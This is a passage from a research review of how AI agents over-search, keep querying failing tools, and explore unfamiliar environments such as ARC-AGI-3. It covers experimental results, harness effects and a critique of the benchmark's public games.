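On average, the first question came 43% of the way through a session for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks within the best window, but they put the window for inputs at roughly the first half of a run, which includes GPT-5.2's average. Their evidence for an early window for goals comes mostly from MCP-Atlas, whereas these sessions took place in TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal information made no clear difference. The percentages also depend on how long a session lasted. An agent that asks at its second action and gives up at its fourth counts as having asked at 50%, although it asked almost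 immediately.

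## Retrieval experiments in which more searching cannot help

Most agents that had to question a person asked too little. Agents with a search tool often make the opposite error and keep searching when more searching cannot help. Researchers can isolate this error by giving agents questions that have no answer or a search tool that has stopped working.

### Questions that have no answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, from January 2026, uses 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about something nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false premise, as in "How many eggs do tigers lay?", or leave out necessary information. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state, and as in DiscoBench, no search can reveal which one the user meant. The answerable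 questions are similar in meaning and length, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to, so that the unanswerable ones can't be identified by style alone.

The correct response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, for example by replying that nobody knows, correcting the premise or asking what the user means. The researchers tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 with and without a search tool. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. The paper reports a 12.8% relative fall in abstention on the unanswerable ones, which is equal to 7 percentage points. Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models dropped only slightly, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

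The typical harm from searching was therefore small, although single cases can be striking. Without search, the model Kimi-K2 correctly replied that nobody has confirmed a location for Atlantis. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

One likely reason is that documents mostly record what people know and seldom mention what they don't. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when every retrieved document contained such a sign, and less than 20% of the time when none did. The documents may not explain this whole difference, because the questions that have such documents may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. Adding ten such documents per question to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Telling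 models that a question might be unanswerable and showing them examples raised it more, from 50% to 63%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about two points.

### Counting excess searches

To count unnecessary searches, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, cut its search record short at different points, and made it answer from what it had found by then. They counted the fewest searches that still produced a correct answer as the number needed. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%.

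In absolute terms, this is only about one unnecessary search for every four questions. The figure also relies on hindsight, since a search that only confirms a correct first guess counts as unnecessary.

A test with OpenAI's o4-mini gives clearer evidence, because the researchers varied the maximum number of searches. They measured resource use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each search added 500 tokens to the total, and text the model read counted a quarter as much as text it wrote.

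| Maximum searches | Correct responses, both kinds of question | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 tokens |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 tokens |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 tokens |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 tokens |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 tokens |

Raising the limit from 3 searches to 19 almost doubled the cost per correct response but did not increase the number of correct responses. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with up to 19.

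Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high didn't help either. The share of correct responses stayed at about 60%, while the cost per correct response nearly tripled. Part of that increase comes from the reasoning itself, so it doesn't show how much more the model searched. OpenAI's deep-research version of o4-mini used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, more than 200 times as many as the simpler GPT-4o-mini without search.

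Poor sources also made models search more. Replacing Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages raised the cost per correct response to 3.6 times what it had been. The paper treats this as over-searching, but some of the extra searches were probably useful, because the six models in this test still answered 70% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 60% when they couldn't search.

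In long conversations, GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on the same final question after a series of answerable questions, while its abstention rate held steady after a series of unanswerable ones. Earlier questions give some hint about what kind of question will come next, but they don't change whether anyone knows the answer to the final one.

### A search tool that fails on schedule

An agent might keep searching because it misjudges the results, because it expects the next search to succeed, or because it judges the results correctly but doesn't act on that judgment. Zhang, Wan and colleagues built an experiment in October to separate these explanations (*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, 2026).

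The agent answers questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. It has a knowledge base of ten paragraphs and can take up to eight actions, each a search, a keyword lookup or the final answer. When the retrieval tool fails, it returns a paragraph from another question's knowledge base. The tool follows one of six schedules. It may work throughout or fail throughout. It may fail for the first one, two or three results and then recover, or it may return two good results and then fail for good. An agent that gives up at the first bad result loses the questions on which the tool would have recovered, but one that never gives up runs out of actions when the tool stays broken.

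The researchers recorded the agent's judgments separately from its actions. At each step, they copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the last result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect what the agent did next. For most agents, they did this on recordings of finished runs.

Wherever agents recorded judgments, they called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of them judged useful results differently. On first seeing a paragraph with a needed fact, four agents called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. Search-R1, a small model that other researchers had trained to search, however, also called 89% of genuine results useless.

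The table covers questions where the tool failed throughout and the agent judged five results in a row useless. Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments come from a separate run on the same questions.

| Agent | Questions with five useless judgments in a row | Questions the agent then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 (0.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 (0.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 (7%) |
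| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 (0.4%) |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 (18%) |

Five of the seven agents in the study therefore answered at most 7% of these questions. Claude Sonnet 5 did better, as described below. Qwen2.5-7B also had the opposite fault of often answering after a single result, which is why the table includes fewer questions for it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer many of the questions from memory. When the harness made it stop searching after the fifth useless result and answer, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions. When it was not forced to stop, it answered only one of them. In one run, it called every result irrelevant and recalled at the sixth step that a person in the question belonged to a band, but it kept searching until it had no actions left.

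The unaided agents didn't know that they had only eight actions, so some might have answered if they had been allowed a few more. A longer test makes this unlikely for two of the small models. With sixteen actions and a tool that always failed, Llama-3.1-8B answered 16 of 300 questions and Qwen3-8B answered 13. The researchers didn't run the longer test on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Optimism about the next search doesn't explain the behaviour well either. In another discarded copy of the conversation, three small models estimated their chance of being right if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

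Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, propose instead that models lose objectivity about results they have searched for themselves. They collected 245 cases in which the results were clearly irrelevant and the right next step was a new query. Models were about 15% to 30% better at rejecting the results when these appeared as outside material than when the conversation showed the model requesting them. But the test records only whether the model opened a page or searched again, and a model that opens a useless page may have misjudged it or may have judged it correctly and opened it anyway. Zhang, Wan and colleagues asked for the judgment directly, and it was accurate even though the agents had made the searches themselves. However, the unrelated paragraphs they used were easy to recognise. With failed results on the question's own topic, the share of correct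 "useless" judgments ranged from 84% to 97%.

### Comparing runs at the same step

An agent's success rate doesn't show what makes it stop searching. Suppose an agent always answers at its sixth action when the tool is broken. It may be reacting to five useless results, or it may answer at the sixth action whatever it has found. Both policies produce the same answers on these questions and behave differently only when conditions change.

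If the tool fails from the start, the number of useless results rises with every step, so an agent that merely stops late looks as if it is counting them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same step rather than early steps with late ones. For example, an agent might judge all five results useless in one run and only the second useful in another. An agent that stops after enough useless results in a row should answer more often in the first run, while one that stops at a fixed step or at a deadline should answer equally often in both.

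The measure, taken over decisions made after three to six results, is the chance that a model answers when every result so far has been useless, minus the chance that it answers when an earlier result was useful. The four open models that ran unaided with their usual prompts all scored slightly below zero, from −0.02 to −0.11.

A negative score isn't necessarily a mistake, because an agent that has found one useful paragraph already has part of the answer and may reasonably finish sooner. So the researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of an earlier useful result from that of the current run of useless ones. They estimated that each further judgment that a result was useless lowered the three smallest models' chance of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised that chance if the models were acting on their judgments.

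### Telling the agent more

The researchers next added information to the prompt to test whether agents would then stop for the right reason. Each cell gives the same-step score and then the share of questions the agent answered correctly across the six schedules.

| Addition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 (19%) | −0.02 (26%) | −0.06 (45%) | −0.07 (51%) |
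| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 (21%) | −0.19 (27%) | −0.32 (42%) | +0.01 (52%) |
| Budget of eight actions | −0.18 (33%) | −0.10 (31%) | −0.20 (46%) | 0.00 (58%) |
| Stopping rule in words | −0.31 (21%) | +0.09 (27%) | −0.18 (44%) | +0.08 (53%) |
| Price per call | −0.18 (33%) | −0.17 (32%) | −0.19 (46%) | +0.09 (58%) |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 (36%) | −0.14 (27%) | −0.15 (43%) | not tested |
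| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 (24%) | +0.37 (33%) | +0.33 (47%) | +0.33 (57%) |

When the tool never worked, permission to answer from memory raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 3% to 29% and Qwen3-8B's from 1% to 20%. The original prompt told agents that they answer questions by interacting with a knowledge base, so these models may have treated answering from memory as against the rules. But permission also made Qwen3-8B give up on the tool too soon. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before getting any genuine result on 55% of questions.

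The budget prompt repeated this permission, showed the number of actions left and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. When the tool never worked, this prompt raised the number of questions answered, out of 300, from 4 to 215 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8 to 235 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 156 to 175 for Qwen2.5-7B. All three models gave more than half of these answers with their last action. Doubling the budget to sixteen actions confirmed that they were responding to the deadline. With a tool that never worked, their median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and they made about twice as many calls with no more success. Qwen3-32B's median moved only from the sixth action to the seventh.

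Continuing to query until the deadline is reasonable if extra calls have no downside and the tool might recover. The budget test therefore shows what these models respond to, but it shows over-querying only if extra calls have a downside.

The price prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 points for each call, so another search was worth making only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. The three smallest models still mostly waited until their last allowed action to answer. They kept searching after judging a long series of results useless, which is better evidence of over-querying than the budget test. Qwen3-32B's decisions to stop did depend partly on its judgments of the results.

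Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the price prompt differently. On the 200 questions in this test, it almost always answered when the tool was broken, and its success across all schedules rose from 52% to 66%. It no longer searched until it ran out of actions, but when it stopped didn't depend on the evidence. The price prompt also stated the budget, and the researchers didn't test this model with the budget alone, so either piece of information could have caused the change. They had also fixed some formatting errors that had lowered its earlier scores by a few points.

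Another prompt told the models to stop and answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed this rule, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B tended to answer early regardless of how they had judged the results. Showing the small models a running count of the results they had judged useless, and asking them to weigh continuing against answering, didn't make them stop based on the count. Qwen2.5-7B got its best score with this prompt, but only because it answered early on all kinds of question.

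Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode also replaced one error with another. The model answered 97% of questions when the tool was broken, up from 11%. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered before seeing any genuine result 47% of the time.

### When the harness enforces the rule

In the last condition, the harness counted the agent's "useless" judgments. After five in a row, it removed the search and lookup tools for that turn, so the agent could only answer. This design guarantees the positive same-step scores, but not the rise in success rate, which was 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The median action at which the agent answered also stayed the same when the budget doubled.

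To check that the agent's judgments mattered, Zhang, Wan and colleagues replaced them with random ones that labelled results "useless" equally often. The rule did 1 to 3 points better with the real judgments. It did about as well with a simple program that labelled a result useless if it shared few words with the question, so the rule doesn't need a sophisticated method of judging results. The main results held on 300 new questions and on a separate fact-checking task.

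The enforced rule is not the best policy on every measure. For Qwen2.5-7B, stating the budget led to much higher success because it stopped the model from answering too early. The cutoff of five useless results also suits the schedules, in which a tool that fails at first always recovers within three failures. When the researchers delayed recovery until after the fifth failure, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14. Continuing after five useless results is a mistake only if recovery is unlikely by then, and nothing in the prompt indicated how likely it was.

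Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model whose stopping partly followed the evidence. The researchers didn't save most of its judgments, so they compared runs in which the tool had failed from the start with runs in which it had failed only from the third result. At the same step, the model was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had never worked. It answered 69 of 100 questions with a broken tool, 40 of them correctly. With the enforced rule, 51 were right. The rule took effect on 65 of those questions. The unaided model had used up its whole budget on 29 of the 65, compared with 282 of 284 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

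### What a high search count means

The many searches these agents ran probably don't indicate unusual curiosity, because the agents rated almost everything the broken tool returned as useless and still kept querying it. An agent can search a lot because it fails to stop, without any desire for knowledge.

A further test gave agents a second search tool that always worked, so they could now get the missing facts. The prompt described this tool as slower and more expensive, and suggested using it when the main tool didn't help. When the main tool was broken, Llama-3.1-8B usually kept querying it despite considering it useless, and had switched to the second tool by its fourth action on only 17% of questions. It answered 5% of questions correctly, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

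Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had switched sources by the fourth action on 73% and 95% of questions, respectively, often after the first useless result. These models can therefore act on their judgments when there is somewhere else to look. Their trouble in the main experiment may lie in answering without evidence rather than in leaving a bad source.

Long searches can also have a more sensible cause, such as a difficult question that does have an answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied six larger open models on 830 such questions, with a collection of about 100,000 documents to search. Between 77% and 94% of searches, including any pages opened afterwards, added no new evidence. The most accurate model, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question and was right 74% of the time. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b,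 made a median of 33 and was right 38% of the time.

Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones. In roughly half or more of the unsuccessful runs, the agent never found a document containing the answer. Liu, Mao and colleagues call much of this extra searching rational, because an agent that still lacks the answer has a reason to keep looking. By this account, a high number of searches is mainly a symptom of poor queries. It is not evidence that the agent wants to know more than the task requires.

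### Larger collections and newer models

The failing-tool experiment used artificial failures and only ten paragraphs per question. Five of its seven agents were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the two Claude models went through fewer conditions. Real tools also fail in less obvious ways, by returning partial or outdated information.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) ran a companion experiment with newer models and a much larger collection, an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They removed the passages containing the answers to 557 questions. In the prompt, they told agents to search no more than eight times and to reply "unknown" if they couldn't answer. The ranges below cover two sets of questions.

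| Model | Average searches | Replied "unknown" | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 to 6.4 | 16% to 41% | 9% to 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.2 to 4.1 | 1% to 2% | 28% to 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 to 3.3 | 0.4% to 2% | 41% to 42% |

The two newer models stopped well before the limit, so they did not show the endless searching seen in the failing-tool experiment. However, they almost never reported that they had found nothing. About half of Claude Opus 5.5's responses were wrong, although the automatic scoring probably overstates this figure.

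Chandradevan and colleagues then had the tool report that it had found no reliable results. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied "unknown" much more often, but the newer models' rate of "unknown" replies hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 searched more, nearly twice as often on one set of questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 searched about as much as before. An instruction to reply "unknown" unless the results supported an answer raised the newer models' average rate of "unknown" replies from 1% to 17%. It also increased Claude Opus 5.5's searches from 2.3 to 4.0 on one set and from 3.3 to 5.2 on the other. None of those extra searches could have found the answer, but the model could not have detected that the passages were gone.

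## Exploration of unfamiliar environments

In an unfamiliar environment, an agent may not know which actions are possible, what they do or what counts as success, so it has to learn by trying things out. Most models did this badly in early 2026, but by autumn the strongest ones outperformed most people on the leading test.

### Free exploration

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues tested exploration separately from any task. They put agents in three text-based environments for up to 100 steps: ALFWorld, a household simulation; ScienceWorld, a science simulation; and TextCraft, where an agent gathers materials and combines them using recipes it has to discover.

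Coverage is the share of facts on the researchers' list that the agent discovers. The list covers places, objects and possible actions, and a program compiled it from each simulation's internal state. An action counts only if the agent carries it out successfully, so an agent gets no credit for assuming that a drawer opens. In one run, an agent picked up a book, then tried and failed to take a laptop as well, which taught it that it could carry only one object at a time.

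The agent then wrote notes about the environment. A second agent, the small open model Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks there with and without the notes. The table gives the average steps and coverage in each environment, and the average change in the second agent's success rate.

| Explorer | Household | Science | Crafting | Average coverage | Effect of its notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 steps, 19% | 63 steps, 32% | 51 steps, 15% | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
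| Qwen3-4B | 19 steps, 36% | 88 steps, 29% | 22 steps, 21% | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 steps, 37% | 98 steps, 34% | 66 steps, 22% | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 steps, 52% | 51 steps, 39% | 31 steps, 58% | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 steps, 97% | 98 steps, 89% | 97 steps, 83% | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

The small models failed in different ways. In the household environment, Qwen3-4B stopped after 19 of its 100 steps, having found about a third of the facts. In the science environment, Llama-3.1-8B used almost all its steps but found no larger a share of the facts, so a long exploration isn't necessarily thorough. Claude Opus 4.5 also stopped early in the household environment, but by then it had found nearly everything.

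The test had no penalty for taking more steps, so agents that stopped with most of the environment undiscovered explored too little if any of the remaining facts could be useful. Agents were told in the prompt to finish when they felt they had explored enough, so those that stopped early probably misjudged how much was left rather than deciding to save steps.

Claude's notes clearly helped the second agent, raising its success rate in the science environment from about 5% to 17%. It is less certain that the small models' notes did harm. A drop of 2.2 points in the household environment is only six tasks out of 274. The notes of all three small models lowered success in all three environments, but the comparisons within each environment share a baseline, so one lucky baseline run would make all three models' notes look harmful there. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B's notes are also identical to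 those the paper gives elsewhere for that model using its own notes, so they may not come from the second agent. If the harm is real, it is another case of a model doing worse when given information it didn't have to gather.

The agents explored because the researchers told them to. The prompt described the agent as curious, made fully understanding the environment its goal, and told it to try everything, even when the result seemed obvious. Claude's high coverage therefore shows that it can explore thoroughly when asked, but not that it would do so without being asked. The small models' results look worse given this prompt, because the models can't have thought that exploration was unwanted. Further training can raise or lower coverage, depending on what it rewards.

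Coverage also gives every fact equal weight, however useful it is. Claude took an average of 62 steps to explore a household, while one agent with good notes needed seven to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. Mapping the whole household first makes sense for an agent that will do many chores there, but an agent with a single chore may do better to look only for what it needs.

### Games without instructions

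The ARC Prize Foundation, which produces a series of reasoning tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and described it in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each test is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent has up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell, and it sees the new grid after each action. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. In March, the standard prompt was little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

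The designers left out numbers, letters and familiar symbols, and tried not to make the games resemble existing ones. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine these with new ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten completed every level. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for a competition.

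The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. To get the baseline for a level, the designers rank the people who completed it by how many actions they used and take the person in the middle. If *h* is that person's number of actions and *a* is the agent's, the agent's score for a completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

In the technical report's example, a person completes a level in 10 actions and an AI system needs 100. The ratio of human to AI actions is 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 1%. An agent that took 20 actions would score 25%. Squaring increases the penalty for wasted actions, and the upper limit on the ratio prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

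Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the last contributes 5/15. An agent that completes only the first three can get at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, however quickly it plays. The final score is the average over all games.

The Foundation also stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, so a model in an official test would never reach the 100 actions in the example. The lowest possible score for completing a level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

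The best model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. A model could score 0.5% by completing the first of six levels at a human pace in about one game out of ten, and no other levels. Some people completed each game, which is what the Foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of them. The typical tester did less well, and OpenAI later estimated that the average person scored 48% on the public games.

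Trial and error had done better in a preview competition in 2025. The winner, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The language models played different games in March, but the winning method shows that an agent can make progress by trying a great many actions without understanding much of the rules.

### Correct observations and wrong rules

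The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why. The reviewers wrote down the right strategy for each public game, used coding agents to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

In the most common failure, the model correctly identified what an action did but not what that meant for the game. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth action that one key rotated a container and another poured paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container to face the right way before pouring, and it scored zero. Too little exploration wasn't the problem, because the model had already found both effects.

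Both models also mistook new games for games from their training data. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout and wasted its actions testing rules that didn't apply.

In a third kind of failure, a model completes one level despite misunderstanding the game, then carries the misunderstanding into the next. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but the model kept a version of its old theory and never recovered.

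Opus 4.7 could have found its mistake in ka59 with a few clicks chosen to test its theory. Not testing it was a form of under-exploration, similar to models settling early on one option in bandit tasks, except that Opus settled on an explanation. GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem in a game based on mirrored movement. It identified the mirror effect but kept returning to other ideas, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Acting on the correct explanation would have helped it more than exploring further.

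The review doesn't give a count for each kind of failure. GPT-5.5's replays also came from a special mode that made the model describe its thinking, because its standard runs returned no reasoning. The examples are still good evidence that these models often had the facts they needed and inferred the wrong rules from them.

### Memory and the harness

Forgetting may explain some of this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes two features of the official harness that made it hard for GPT-5.6 Sol to learn from its actions. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one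 character per cell the model could see no more than about 42 past grids.

OpenAI kept the reasoning between actions and used "compaction", which summarises older material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the service it used for this test, so it has an interest in a higher score, but the explanation is plausible because exploring has little value for an agent that can't keep what it learns.

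A harness that also organised the model's thinking produced an even larger improvement. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything they had seen so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games in this harness. The researchers used more reasoning to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raised the figure somewhat, but the same model had scored 13% and 38% in two other harnesses. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported a similar improvement with its own harness, which raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

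These gains fit the replay review, because the program-writing harness helped with the step at which Opus 4.7 had failed in cd82. They are less informative about how a model would do in a new environment, because the makers of a harness can study the public games, and such work can transfer poorly. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness developed on three public games that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a different game.

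ARC Prize responded to OpenAI by defending its standard setup as a way to compare models fairly without provider-specific settings, according to The Decoder. Since September, it has reported results for two harnesses, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

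### GPT-6 Astra and the autumn models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the model's scores on the semi-private games at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
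| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, reasoning effort greatly affected the score, but more effort didn't always raise it, since scores were higher with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort had little effect on the score.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised the organization, which had expected AI systems to need many more exploratory actions than people even when the systems could complete the games.

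Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game, it invented a shorthand for the positions and lengths of moving parts and used it to write plans several moves ahead. In a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver, added the rules for combat and moving guards as it discovered them, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Models could not build tools like these in the bandit experiments. However, ARC Prize's outside testers made the code-running harness, so its design may have encouraged Astra to write them.

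The newest scores come from different harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to November 20, lists 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't name the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter. It scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a Standard score of 79%, so its 97.72% must also have come with a provider adapter.

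| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% mixes the two harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, but scores within the Standard harness alone still rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that the Foundation reworded the prompt around June to invite models to carry notes forward. The new wording may have contributed a little, but it can't explain much of the later rise, because Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5%.

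Training on similar games could explain more. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers' models had seen a great deal of material resembling the two earlier ARC tests, whether or not anyone intended it. The designers made the semi-private games unlike the public ones to prevent a repeat. Nobody has shown that such training produced the autumn results, but new games would be less unfamiliar to a model that had practised on thousands of small games without instructions.

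The ability is also far from universal. In October and November, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 2.55%. Inkling 2 Small had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which supplies examples and only requires the model to infer the rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same on ARC-AGI-2, 83.9%, but 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from given examples is evidently not enough when an agent has to produce the examples through its own actions and remember them. The list doesn't show which harness each model used, so some of the difference may come from the harness.

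### Can blind play win the public games?

Liew argued in *Explore Before You Solve* (May 2026) that the public games don't measure the exploration they are supposed to require. He claimed that an agent can win all 25 without intelligent exploration. By his count, ten can be won with a single action taken without looking, five with a click after the agent has seen what clicking does, and eight with one action repeated 50 to 200 times. The other two require a repeated key press and a varied series of actions. If this were right, a high score could come from a lucky habit, such as always clicking first.

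Some of Liew's own results count against this. His random player had 200 actions per game and won none of the 25 games. If one ordinary action were enough to win ten of them, the random player would probably have won some.

Many of the wins may instead come from a fault in the software. Liew found that in 18 of the games, a click without coordinates caused an error that the software reported as a win. He says his agent's results don't rely on the fault. But in the game the agent won most reliably, the software logged an error immediately before the win in each of four runs, and he acknowledges he hasn't confirmed how the agent won.

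The scores are also not comparable with the official ones. Each of his agent's wins added 0.0529 to its average over 25 games, which is exactly 1.15² divided by 25, so he seems to have given a whole game the highest score possible for one level. Under the official rules, a game can add at most 0.04 to the average, and only if the agent completes every level, which a single action can't do in a game with six levels.

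The Foundation's checks are weaker evidence against the claim about repeated actions. They required that random players never complete a level after the first in up to a million steps, but a random player would almost never press the same key 100 times in a row. Even so, Liew probably counted something less than a full win, because he reports that people needed between 350 and 1,843 actions to finish the eight games concerned, compared with 50 to 200 presses of one key.

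The models' results are a more direct test of whether blind play is enough. Liew lists cn04 and bp35 as games that one click wins. Yet Opus 4.7 spent much of its opening in cn04 clicking on things and scored zero, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on bp35 both with and without a special harness. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the public games, and that average nearly tripled when it could remember its reasoning. This would also make little sense if blind play were enough.

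The Foundation says that scores on the public games are not a valid measure of progress, and this weaker version of the criticism is correct. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, anyone can study them, and the Foundation has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. OpenAI's 38.3% and the results from Zeng and colleagues are therefore better evidence about harnesses than about how well models explore new environments. GPT-6 Astra's scores come from the semi-private games, and Liew himself regards the hidden games as the real test.

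His competition entry searched through possible sequences of actions offline before playing, then carried out a solution it had found. It scored 30% on the competition's public leaderboard. This raises a separate problem, because an agent that can rehearse this way learns about the game without using any actions that count. ARC Prize's official tests of language models avoid the problem by giving the models no tools.

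### What action efficiency measures

Every action in ARC-AGI-3 either helps the agent learn or moves it towards winning, and many do both. The score combines learning and progress. To estimate how much a player explored, one could take the player's total actions and subtract the fewest that someone who already knew the game would need. The Foundation estimated that minimum for its games, but its analysis of Astra compares the model only with the human baseline. That comparison doesn't show whether Astra needed fewer experiments than people or carried out its plans more efficiently once it understood the game.

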